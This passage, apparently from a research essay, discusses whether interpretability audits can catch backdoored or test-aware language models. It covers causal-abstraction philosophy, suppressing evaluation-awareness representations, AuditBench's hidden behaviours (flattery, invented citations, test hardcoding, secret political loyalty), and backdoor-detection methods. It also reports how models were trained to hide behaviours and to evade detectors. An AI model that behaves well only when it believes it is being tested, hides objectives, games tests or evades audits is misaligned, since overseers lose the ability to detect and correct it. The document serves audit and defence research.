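A feature's effect profile lists its effects on the target across contexts. A profile that misses an ordinary rare trigger is still almost right. Suppose a feature in the coding assistant is active when the log records one of the assistant's own mistakes. In this invented example, activating the feature lowers the chance of deletion from 10% to 2% in contexts that the assistant treats as tests, and raises it from 10% to 60% in all others. If the assistant treated all but one context in 100,000 as tests, the average effect would be −7.9994 percentage points instead of −8. An auditor who missed that one context would have an incomplete profile but a good description of what the feature normally does.

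Now let the assistant treat every audit prompt as a test and 5% of real prompts as tests. The audit still gives −8 points. The average effect in real use is

0.05 × (−8) + 0.95 × 50 = 47.1 points.

The audit gets the sign of the effect wrong. An auditor would conclude that this feature restrains deletion, and might amplify it as a safeguard. The auditor would put it in the same cell as a feature that lowers deletion by 8 points everywhere. The data would look unusually good because the effect is the same in every test, and a statistic such as Hoang and colleagues' average similarity would show perfect consistency.

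In the toy model, let t = 1 mean that the situation is real. The rule "output m" is then right in every test. But if k = 1 in half of the states, and t = 1 in 95% of real use, the rule is right only 52.5% of the time in real use.

How often real features reverse like this is unknown. The experiments by peralice and by Hsu and Arnesen can't answer the question because they measured whole behaviours. The closest evidence comes from Niyigaba and colleagues, who ablated attention heads that had little effect when the prompt asked for correct answers but helped suppress correct answers when the prompt rewarded failure.

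### Suppressing the representation of being tested

If the model represents "I am being tested" somewhere, an auditor with access to its activations can create the missing context by changing that representation without changing the test. If this works, the auditor chooses p, so a few tests could distinguish two states that always differ when the representation is off.

There is some reason to think this can work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report that linear probes can detect evaluation awareness in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, and several studies have shifted safety-relevant behaviour by steering along related directions or ablating them. Anthropic did this with its own models. The only figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from a secondary source, the Longterm Wiki. According to the wiki, when a vector contrasting tests with conversations was suppressed, verbalised awareness fell from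 about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports a milder result. Inhibiting the representations modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, chiefly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.7, deception and important omissions increased slightly more than in earlier models, but the effect was still modest.

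Reading these as estimates of what the models do in real use assumes that the researchers found the right representation. The two sets of text they contrast to derive such a vector may differ in other ways. In *EvalDetectBench*, which model wrote a real-use transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the judges found it, and all the judges found Claude's transcripts the most natural. A vector from a carelessly chosen contrast could therefore partly encode writing style. Hsu and Arnesen's results also suggest that if behaviour depends on what the model thinks the test measures, switching off a general sense of being tested may leave that belief in place.

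Suppressing evaluation awareness also works only if the model uses the representation that the researchers alter. A direction can detect evaluation awareness well even if steering along it doesn't change that awareness. In Opus 4.6, steering reduced verbalised awareness but had little effect on the unverbalised kind. So if suppression leaves behaviour unchanged, the behaviour may not depend on being tested, or the model may still have recognised the test and stopped mentioning it.

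Finally, the change has to leave the rest of the computation normal. Anthropic suggests that it may not, because considering whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse, in real use as well as in evaluations. If so, suppressing the representation would make the model worse at spotting misuse, and the extra cooperation would tell us little about real use. thezvi remarks that this shouldn't be hard to check. One way would be to see whether the unaltered model considers the possibility of a test when it refuses real attempts at misuse.

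These uncertainties can greatly change the estimated rate of misbehaviour in real use. Suppose an audit finds no misbehaviour before suppression and 4% after. The model might misbehave 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, with the suppression working in only 40% of transcripts. Or it might misbehave 1% of the time, with side effects of the steering adding the other 3 percentage points. The expected rates differ tenfold, and the audit result alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

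A developer with matched cases from real use, as OpenAI has, could check whether suppressing the representation moves a model's behaviour in tests toward its behaviour in similar real situations, and whether adding the representation in real cases moves it the other way. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much of the change any disturbance of that size would cause. These checks are possible only for situations that have already come up in real use, and the blackmail and murder scenarios were staged because they hadn't.

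Suppressing the representation of "being tested" in a five-message conversation shows an auditor only how the model behaves over five messages that it takes to be real. If a behaviour appears only after hundreds of steps, the auditor still has to run a test that long and keep the representation suppressed throughout.

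## Whether a group that splits only on rare inputs is a mistake

When a trigger separates two activations that had the same effect in every test, the researcher who grouped them may not have made a mistake. Philosophers have argued about similar cases, such as whether total cholesterol can cause heart disease, and their arguments support three verdicts. On the strict view, the group was never a causal variable. On the range view, it was a causal variable for the conditions in which the researcher tested it, and nobody should require more than that. On the interaction view, the group was sound, and the mistake was to leave out the trigger as a second variable that changes the group's effect.

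### The case for calling it a mistake

The strict view rests on a short argument:

1. A variable is a cause only if setting it to a given value has a definite effect.
2. Setting a cell means putting the network into one of the cell's states.
3. In a merged cell, two of these states have different effects in some possible context.
4. Therefore setting the cell has no definite effect, and the cell is not a causal variable.

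Premise 1 comes from the cholesterol example in Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They call the manipulation of a variable ambiguous if setting the variable does not determine the values of its underlying causes. In their example, which uses invented numbers, HDL and LDL are each low or high, and total cholesterol is medium whenever exactly one of them is high.

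| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In this example, the probability of heart disease in the population is about 0.48. A drug that sets total cholesterol to medium could therefore lower a patient's risk to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8.

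Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to report the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium. A researcher could give both numbers, average them weighted by how likely each combination is, answer "can't tell", or give one number as if it were the whole answer. They call the last option misleading and point out that a randomised trial would produce it, since the results wouldn't show that they depended on how the drug worked. A patching experiment can mislead in the same way. If every replacement activation comes from an ordinary prompt, the researcher gets one result for the cell, and it depends on which of the cell's states those prompts produced.

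Merging can also be harmless for one target but not for another. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 for both medium combinations, so setting total cholesterol to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease, whose probability is 0.2 if HDL is low and 0.9 if it is high. Similarly, Llama's sums of 3 and 15 led to the same month but gave different answers in an addition prompt.

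In the toy model, the cell m = 0 contains (0, 0) and (0, 1), whose outputs differ by 1 when the trigger is present. The two medium-cholesterol cases differ by only 0.7. By the strict argument, the cell fails for the same reason total cholesterol does.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because total cholesterol is ambiguous for ordinary patients on ordinary diets, while the cell m = 0 is ambiguous only when the trigger is present. Premise 3 doesn't account for this difference because it requires only some possible context, however strange.

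### What survives if every context counts

Most causal claims have unstated conditions. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it, until the weight is too heavy and the spring deforms. This shows where the rule stops working, but nobody concludes that weight never caused the stretching.

Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls this property stability, which concerns whether a causal relationship still holds when background conditions change. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, argued that invariance is the kind of stability that matters. On this view, a useful generalisation must hold over some range of conditions but can fail outside it. Premise 1 should then require a definite effect within a stated range. Setting m = 0 always gives an output of 0 when the trigger is absent, so the cell is a causal variable for that range.

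The main argument for the range view is that the strict view would probably give each activation its own cell. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost never give a language model exactly the same activation at the last position. If "every possible context" includes every value that the other activations could take, then for any two different activations, some context will probably make later layers respond at least slightly differently. The partition would then be as complicated as the network it was meant to summarise.

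Spirtes and Scheines face a version of this problem with faithfulness, an assumption researchers often make when inferring causes from data. Under this assumption, variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, never because some probabilities happen to match. This rules out their harmless merge, which depends on two probabilities both being exactly 0.3, so they weaken the assumption to allow it.

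However, stability alone doesn't determine how coarse a variable should be. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that following Woodward's account leads to explanations at too low a level, or at so high a level that they are nearly empty. In the toy model, for example, the cause "whatever makes the model output 0" has a definite effect in every context but doesn't explain anything.

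The range view also makes it easy to defend a claim by shrinking its range. If an auditor's prompts all look like tests, a cell learned from them may be a causal variable for contexts that look like tests. That claim is true, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know how the model behaves in ordinary use. Unlike a spring's limit, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, a backdoor lets anyone who knows its trigger take the model out of its tested range on purpose.

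### Adding the missing variable

Suppose a sleeping pill is safe on its own and dangerous with alcohol. The dose is still a cause, but its effect depends on alcohol, so a study that ignored alcohol would be leaving out a variable. The interaction view treats the trigger in the same way.

This works neatly if every state of the toy model has k = 1, as it might if the developers had built the reversal into the weights. The output is then

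m XOR t,

where t is the trigger. Both variables have definite effects once the other is fixed, so the researcher can keep the two cells, m = 0 and m = 1, and add t.

It doesn't work if k differs between states. With m = 0 and t = 1, the output still depends on k, so the manipulation is ambiguous even after the researcher adds t. The full rule is

m XOR (k AND t),

which requires k as well. Since k is part of the state, the original grouping did leave out something about the activations, and the researcher can't correct it by describing the context alone.

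With k included, the interaction view distinguishes the same four states as the strict view. The views then differ only in how they treat m. A strict critic would discard the two old cells, while a defender of the interaction view would keep m as one of three variables, along with everything the researcher learned about it from ordinary prompts.

| View | Verdict on the cell m = 0 | What a correct report contains |
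| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | Not a causal variable, because its states differ when t = 1 | Four cells |
| Range | A causal variable when t = 0 | Two cells, and the condition that the trigger is absent |
| Interaction | A causal variable whose effect depends on k and t | The rule m XOR (k AND t) |

Haghighat and Janzing give a way to measure how much each variable contributes to a rare event. They represent events as yes-or-no variables, some of which may be context events that control whether a cause passes on its effect. They score how well setting X explains an event as

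1 − log P(event after setting X) / log P(event).

The score is 1 if setting X makes the event certain and 0 if it makes no difference.

Suppose that in the toy model m = 0, k = 1 in half of the states, and the trigger appears in one context in 100,000. The event, an output of 1, then has probability 0.000005. Setting t = 1 raises this to 0.5, for a score of 0.94. Setting k = 1 raises it only to 0.00001, for a score of 0.06. If half of the contexts contained the trigger and only one state in 100,000 had k = 1, the scores would be swapped. The rarer factor gets the higher score, much as people say that a match caused a fire and treat the oxygen as background.

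Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, calls the choice between causes and background conditions the causal selection problem. She reports that most people since John Stuart Mill have thought it has only a pragmatic answer, and she proposes a principled one based on a trade-off between abstraction and stability. In the toy model, adding k and t to a description of m makes it more stable but less abstract. How much stability k and t add depends on how many of the relevant contexts contain the trigger, so applying the trade-off still requires choosing the contexts.

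### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) distinguishes whether a network implements an algorithm from whether the algorithm explains what the network does. People in this dispute tend to conflate the two questions.

On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after a translation. A translation is a one-to-one redescription of the network's variables, such as a rotation of the axes in one layer. Anyone claiming that a network implements an algorithm has to specify which translations are allowed. On a fixed set of inputs without the trigger, the toy model implements the algorithm "output m".

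If any translation is allowed, though, this standard is extremely easy to meet. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that any network then implements any algorithm for its task, under some assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, and different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. Every layer must also have, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task.

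Roughly, the proof works because a translation of unlimited complexity can act as a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so the table can identify the input behind any activation. Every output is reachable, so the table can supply an activation for each swap that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues compare the result to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation.

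Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. A flexible nonlinear translation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

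Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. Someone with the right translation can control the network as the algorithm predicts, and Geiger and colleagues think a minimal notion of implementation that requires only this is useful. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. They also describe the translations as gerrymandered and say that Sutter and colleagues found them strikingly hard to learn. That is only partly right, because accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of translation for one algorithm, which copies the first of four inputs, but the translations for the Juana task were learnable even on untrained networks.

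They require the variables in an explanation to generalise, for three reasons. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and usually want to know what it will do in other cases. They may also want to predict how further training will change it. And a task such as summarising text is open-ended, so no list of inputs covers it.

Their example is a child who can judge whether two pairs of pictures are alike, as the hand-built network does with pairs of shapes. The child succeeds with shapes and faces, which suggests that some internal state represents "these two are the same". If the child fails with arrows pointing up and down, that state represented sameness only within a limited domain.

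The statement "These activations make the model output 0" may be true of a merged cell on every input the researcher tried, and it then supports a claim about implementation on those inputs. If the researcher also uses it to explain a model that people will use on new prompts, they are predicting what happens on those prompts, and a trigger can make that prediction false. Merging the activations is a mistake only if the researcher makes that prediction.

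Accuracy on held-out examples built in the same way as the training examples is not enough to show that a variable generalises. Sutter and colleagues measured this, and the untrained models still passed. Allowing only linear maps doesn't solve the problem either. In later work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can falsely link a direction that separates inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output, if the separation is clean enough.

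They also found a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to represent whether the ones digits in an addition carry over. Swapping it changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts, so that the model answered 81 for 27 + 64, for example. But deleting the two dimensions that contained the feature lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They conclude that the model can do the addition without it, but caution that other components may have made up for the loss.

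Geiger and colleagues also consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input. An algorithm that included the exception would match the network exactly, but they suggest that the simpler one may explain more, for instance if the exception is an error that the larger system tends to correct. This is a good reason to ignore an accidental slip, but not a backdoor, because the developers wanted the reversed answer and the network has no tendency to correct it. It would therefore be wrong to use the simpler description of the toy model, that it computes m and occasionally slips.

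### Two clerks

Ada and Ben approve payments at the same office. They follow the same rulebook and make the same decisions for thirty years. Before Ben started, someone told him that he must release the money, whatever the rulebook requires, if a caller ever says "the heron is late". Ben intends to obey, but no caller ever says it.

A manager who puts both Ada and Ben in the group "clerks who follow the rulebook" has merged two states with different effects. On the strict view, assigning a clerk from this group to the desk has no definite effect on payments, because the result of one possible call depends on which clerk answers it. This view is partly right, because Ben has an instruction that Ada lacks, and it would change the result of that call.

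On the range view, the group did everything the manager needed. No prediction based on it failed in thirty years, and a personnel file that recorded every difference in how two clerks might respond to any imaginable call would be useless. On the interaction view, the manager should keep the group and add both the phrase and whether someone has briefed the clerk. The phrase alone isn't enough, because Ada would ignore it.

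The three views are compatible with the same facts, including what each clerk would do on every possible call, but they differ on which calls count. The same explanation covers both clerks if the question is why the office paid out what it did over thirty years, but not if the question is whether to trust either of them with a larger account.

Kinney and Watson make this dependence on purposes explicit. In their version of causal feature learning, the researcher specifies how much a decision-maker values each outcome, and merges options if all of them are best for that person or none is. Suppose each clerk is worth £100 a day to the office, and it would lose £1 million if Ben obeyed the phrase. A manager who thinks nobody will ever say the phrase values both clerks at £100 and merges them. A manager who thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each day that someone will say it values Ben at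 £90 and the other clerk at £100, and so separates them.

Suppose a third clerk steals £50 a day and is therefore worth £50. The rule puts him in the same group as Ben because neither is the best choice, although he steals every day and Ben has never stolen anything. The grouping is right for someone hiring one clerk, but it would be a poor guide for someone deciding whom to report to the police.

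According to Ross, in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective*, the philosopher Elliott Sober holds that how much detail scientists include depends on how much they are interested in, which is a matter of taste. That seems reasonable when a biologist chooses between describing a cell and describing its molecules. It is less reasonable for the clerks, because the manager who chooses the group may not be the one who loses the money.

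The three views therefore disagree about whose purposes determine the range of contexts. The manager cares about ordinary calls and can reasonably leave out the phrase. Customers with money in the account have a stake in any call that could empty it, however unlikely. The phrase isn't rare for the person who briefed Ben, because that person can say it any day. An insurer that relies on the manager's list of clerks who follow the rulebook also adopts the manager's range of calls, which may not suit the insurer's purposes.

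## What an audit can conclude from effect-defined features

People who commission an audit of a model usually want a plain answer to whether it has some dangerous behaviour. Suppose the auditor has a list of effect-defined features, meaning features that researchers identified or checked by changing them and measuring the output. There is a tempting way to get from the list to an answer:

1. These features capture everything that affects the model's output.
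2. None of them produces the harmful behaviour in our tests.
3. Therefore the model doesn't have the harmful behaviour.

### Where the argument fails

Suppose the harmful behaviour in the toy model is the reversed answer. An auditor who tests the model only on inputs without the trigger will list m as the only feature, which makes statement 1 false.

Averaging effects over the test inputs can lead to the same incomplete list, even if the tests include the trigger. If the auditor lists k anyway, averaging makes k appear to do almost nothing, which undermines statement 2 instead.

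Statement 1 can also fail because the auditor never collected the relevant activations. When the trigger is part of the activation, features learned from ordinary prompts may describe the triggered activation poorly. This happened with the Gaperon dictionaries whose approximations did not preserve the switch to German.

The conclusion can be false even if statements 1 and 2 are true. The auditor may have a complete list of features but test them only in contexts that the model recognises as tests, or may change only one feature at a time. For example, suppose the trigger t is part of the toy model's state, and the auditor starts from m = 0, k = 0 and t = 0. Setting only k or only t to 1 leaves the output at 0, but setting both to 1 changes the output to 1.

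Zeng and colleagues measured a combined effect like this in Gemma-2-9B, recording how much the score for the attacker's chosen label rose relative to the score for the correct one. Adding the trigger phrase to a clean model's input raised this relative score by 0.5, and switching to the poisoned model without the phrase raised it by less than 0.1. Doing both raised it by 18.7. The two factors here are a phrase and a set of weights rather than two features, but testing either one alone would miss the effect in the same way.

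### The conclusion that does follow

Suppose the auditor draws n contexts at random from a collection Q, tries every chosen setting of the listed features in each, and never sees the harmful behaviour. The auditor can be 95% confident that these settings produce the behaviour in fewer than 3/n of the contexts in Q.

This is a claim about Q, and extending it to real use takes two more numbers. Let u be the share of real use that consists of contexts Q can't produce. Let w be the largest factor by which any context that Q can produce is more common in real use than in Q. Then

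rate in real use < u + 3w/n.

In the worst case, the behaviour appears in all of the uncovered part, which contributes u. The covered part contributes at most w times the behaviour's rate in the tests.

For example, if n = 15,000, w = 2 and u = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 + 0.0004, or 1.04%. Ten times as many tests lower it only to 1.004%, because nearly all of it comes from u. More tests from Q can't reduce or measure u, so the auditor has to estimate it by comparing the tests with real use. For the coding assistant that recognises every test and mistakes 5% of real prompts for tests, u is 0.95, so the bound is useless.

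*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) already reports results in something like this form. It ran an AI agent repeatedly on office tasks and counted the runs in which the agent did damage. It reports tasks with no damage in 8 runs as "no damage observed", with a 95% interval for the damage rate that extends up to 0.369. For 16 runs without damage, the interval extends up to 0.206. On another task, the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs. If that is the true rate, a test of 8 runs would miss the damage about a third of the time.

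### AuditBench

These bounds assume that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for. To study auditing without that knowledge, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess by showing it replies that reveal nothing. For some, they also penalised replies that confess.

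The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and a classifier counted the investigation as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each model and set-up.

Some of the tools only change how the investigator prompts the target. Prefilling forces the first words of the target's reply. User sampling has the target write the user's next message. Text completion gives the target raw text without the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, another model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results at once.

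| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Without scaffolding, the investigator often failed to use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

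Five tools worked on the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and activation oracles (models that describe activations in words). On average, they raised investigators' success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. With the tougher training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points, whether the model had learned from documents or conversations. Investigators succeeded 22.2% of the time on average with the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the tougher training, and no tool added more than 2.1 points.

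Some of the behaviours appear only in particular contexts. One model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, and none of the internal tools helped, perhaps because they mostly read activations from 50 general prompts, which gave the model no reason to think it was talking to an Anthropic researcher. Scaffolded user sampling found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which supplied the context that reveals the behaviour.

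Feature-based tools can still provide useful leads. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. An investigator using only chat discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoder features related to regulation and government, the investigator knew what to ask about and succeeded in 8. With activation oracles, the investigator succeeded in 14. Another model cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The features pointed to the input and output formats of competition problems, but the investigators didn't work out what that meant.

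An audit's success rate also determines how much a failed search should lower the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has one, and the auditor can check every guess and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of hidden behaviours, finding nothing lowers the probability from 10% to 4.5%. If it finds 22.2%, the probability only falls to 8%. Real hidden behaviours may be harder to find, since Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind tends to leave readable traces.

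### Blind audits by people, and audits of triggered behaviour

AuditBench grew out of an earlier experiment with human auditors, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams that didn't know the objective found it. Lamerton and Roger's summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) is that sparse autoencoders could help to recover the objective, and that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. A tendency to exploit rewards can show up in many kinds of request, so this success is weak evidence that auditors would find behaviour with a rare trigger.

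In a narrower case, Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage violence or sabotage in favour of one politician, but only when the user held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. On ordinary conversations, their predictions barely differed from the original model's, so a partition learned from those conversations would have had almost no difference on which to base a split.

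Five standard auditing techniques found nothing when the auditor didn't know the politician, even if they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Each technique had only 30 attempts per model, so the true detection rate could still be as high as about 10%. When the auditor knew the politician, asking directly worked in 7% to 17% of attempts on the main models.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes an audit that distinguished a triggered behaviour from an always-present one. The researchers trained a model to insert security flaws when it inferred that it was working alongside other AI agents. They gave an auditor 36 unlabelled outputs, balanced across conditions, from either this model or a clean one. When asked whether the model had a hidden policy, the auditor almost always said yes, even for the clean one. When asked to name the trigger, it named the presence of other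 agents in 9 of 10 runs on the trained model and in none of 10 on the clean one.

This worked because the sample included both conditions. The triggered flaw appeared only in the multi-agent outputs, while a flaw that the model always inserts would have appeared in both. The researchers call the result a proof of concept because they had put the context that separates the two kinds of flaw into the sample, and they tested only one trained model and one control.

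### Six remedies

Each remedy below repairs part of the argument from features to safety, and each requires the auditor to have something to begin with.

| Remedy | What it can repair | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add suspected triggers to the data | An incomplete list of features | A list of suspects |
| Keep distinctions that have no effect yet | An incomplete list of features | Ordinary activations that already differ |
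| Flag unfamiliar states | Labels given to states nobody sampled | Inputs that contain the trigger or something like it |
| Compare with an earlier version | An incomplete list of features | An earlier version known to be clean |
| Search for separating contexts | Tests that miss the behaviour | A short list of candidates, or signs of partial progress |
| Change internal states directly | Tests that miss the behaviour | The right representation to change |

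### Adding suspected triggers

The most direct remedy is to include the suspected phrases, dates or situations in the data used to learn the features. In the Gaperon models, this produced much better detectors of the trigger, although some of the resulting feature dictionaries still did not preserve the language switch that the trigger causes.

Adapting a dictionary to new kinds of text, such as financial filings, can take little compute. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to do it. Retraining on 100 million tokens took about 39 minutes for GPT-2 and 4 hours for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The paper's own method, which solves for new feature directions with a formula, uses about 2,000 activations and takes under 3 seconds on either model. One test measured how much the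 output changes after removing the 32 most important features, so a higher score means the dictionary found features that matter. On prompts designed to cause false answers, the original GPT-2 dictionary scored 0.74, the retrained one 0.53 and the adapted one 0.96. On Llama-3.1-8B the gain was tiny, from 0.789 to 0.794.

The fast method can't separate a triggered state from an ordinary one if the old dictionary gave both the same feature values. It changes each feature's direction but not which features fire on a given activation or how strongly, so the adapted dictionary still reconstructs both states as the same vector. Separating them requires retraining the part that assigns the values. Neither method helps with a trigger that isn't on the list of suspected triggers.

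### Keeping distinctions that have no effect yet

An auditor can also keep two states separate even if they have had the same effect so far. In the toy model, this means keeping k as a feature even though changing it has no effect in tests without the trigger. Some evidence suggests that ordinary activations contain distinctions worth keeping. Among the 270 bracket networks, attention patterns on ordinary strings helped predict how a network would treat unfamiliar strings, although ablating attention on the ordinary strings changed little.

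Keeping every distinction would defeat the purpose of grouping, because almost every prompt would get its own cell. Even ten extra yes-or-no distinctions would turn an explanation with 20 cells into one with 20,480.

An explanation has to be short enough for a person to follow and can leave out exceptions, whereas an audit is a search for exceptions. A program can do most of that search without testing every cell. Changing each of the ten distinctions alone and in every pair takes 55 runs per context, or 825,000 runs for 15,000 contexts. If the auditor makes the explanation's cells by merging the audit's cells, they can still describe the model with 20 cells while searching the finer ones for problems.

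The auditor still has to merge some activation states. Merging two states is safe in every context if no later part of the network depends on the direction in which they differ, which the auditor can check from the weights. Few directions in a large model are likely to pass this check, partly because most models rescale each activation by its overall size, which depends on every direction. Any other merge relies on the tests, so the audit report should list it as an assumption.

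This remedy fails if the sampled activations don't contain the distinction. If k is 0 in every ordinary activation, the auditor has no differences in k to keep.

### Flagging unfamiliar states

An auditor shouldn't give a state the label of the nearest cell if it is unlike any state they sampled. They can measure how unusual it is and set it aside.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does this with a second model. The researchers train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then measure how much the two models' activations differ on new prompts, as a z-score (the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts). The clean model has learned to imitate the suspect's ordinary computation but not its response to a trigger, so a triggered prompt should score high.

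Prompts with the trigger scored between 6.98 and 205 across all eight backdoored models. In one of these models, the trigger was an obsessive message about Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06, so an auditor could have noticed the topic without guessing the trigger. When the researchers trained that backdoor to evade the method, it worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, though they tried this on just one backdoor.

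Each audit takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. The method works poorly when nothing resembles the trigger, as with an arbitrary password, because only the exact string gives a high score. The researchers warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence." Some high scores will be harmless. The study scored 518 groups of prompts, so flagging the top 5% means reviewing about 26 groups even if the model is clean.

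An auditor can also leave a detector running while people use the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) trains one on how activations change from layer to layer for clean inputs. The detector raises an alert when a new input departs from that pattern. It can respond to a trigger that no auditor found, but only once someone uses that trigger. It could miss backdoors that work through ordinary features, like many of the clean-label attacks that Zeng and colleagues studied.

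### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Two networks can agree on every test and still have different weights. If a backdoor was added during fine-tuning, an auditor who has the original model may be able to detect it by comparing the two models' weights, even without an input that triggers it.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several comparisons on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method works in three steps:

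1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in each layer.
2. Find the directions in activation space that the change affects most.
3. Convert each direction into a ranked list of words, by estimating how a small push along it would change the model's output.

If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. A word naming the backdoor was among the first ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

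The conversion to words uses an average effect. For layer ℓ, it multiplies the direction by

J = average over ordinary text of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation just before the output. This matrix describes what a direction does in ordinary contexts on average. In a refined version, researchers sort ordinary activations into eight groups, average within each, and combine the results with fitted weights. It ranked the backdoor's words higher in all 12 settings than a method that ignores the later layers. The gain may not come entirely from the grouping, because the refined version also computes the derivatives differently.

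On unmodified backdoors, comparing the original and backdoored models' output probabilities on ordinary text did as well as any other method. Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained the backdoored models to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent. This hid the backdoors from comparisons of outputs and activations but had little effect on comparisons of weights. Reordering a model's hidden units, which doesn't change what it computes, hid the backdoors from comparisons of weights but not from the others, so no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

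*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that an auditor can often read part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. But an attacker who knows the method can suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor.

An auditor who finds a trigger phrase in a model's weights still has to test it in a prompt, because finding it doesn't prove that it triggers anything. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for tokens the model has learned to recognise, ranked the trigger as high in a control as in the backdoored model.

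Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between two models' activations. The best feature fired only on triggered samples, but on just 25% of them. No feature could have scored higher, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples (125 of 2,500), and 500 samples contained the trigger. The experiment therefore can't show how many triggered samples the method would miss.

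All of this requires an earlier version known to be clean. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that there may not be one. If the backdoor entered during the original training, both versions may contain it. An auditor can instead compare the model with an unrelated one, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents this as a way to find leads that need checking by other methods.

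### Searching for separating contexts

Only finding a context that separates the merged activations can settle whether the merge was wrong. In AuditBench, diverse prompts from scaffolded tools revealed behaviours that a clever investigator missed in conversation, which is evidence that variety helps.

*SilentCall* (2026), which studied a backdoor triggered by the date, proposes an evaluation that varies everything a real deployment might vary, including the available tools and the randomness of the model's answers. It would test more intensively wherever the behaviour began to shift. The method is untested and relies on the behaviour shifting gradually, so it would get no signal from a backdoor that does not respond to inputs that nearly match its trigger.

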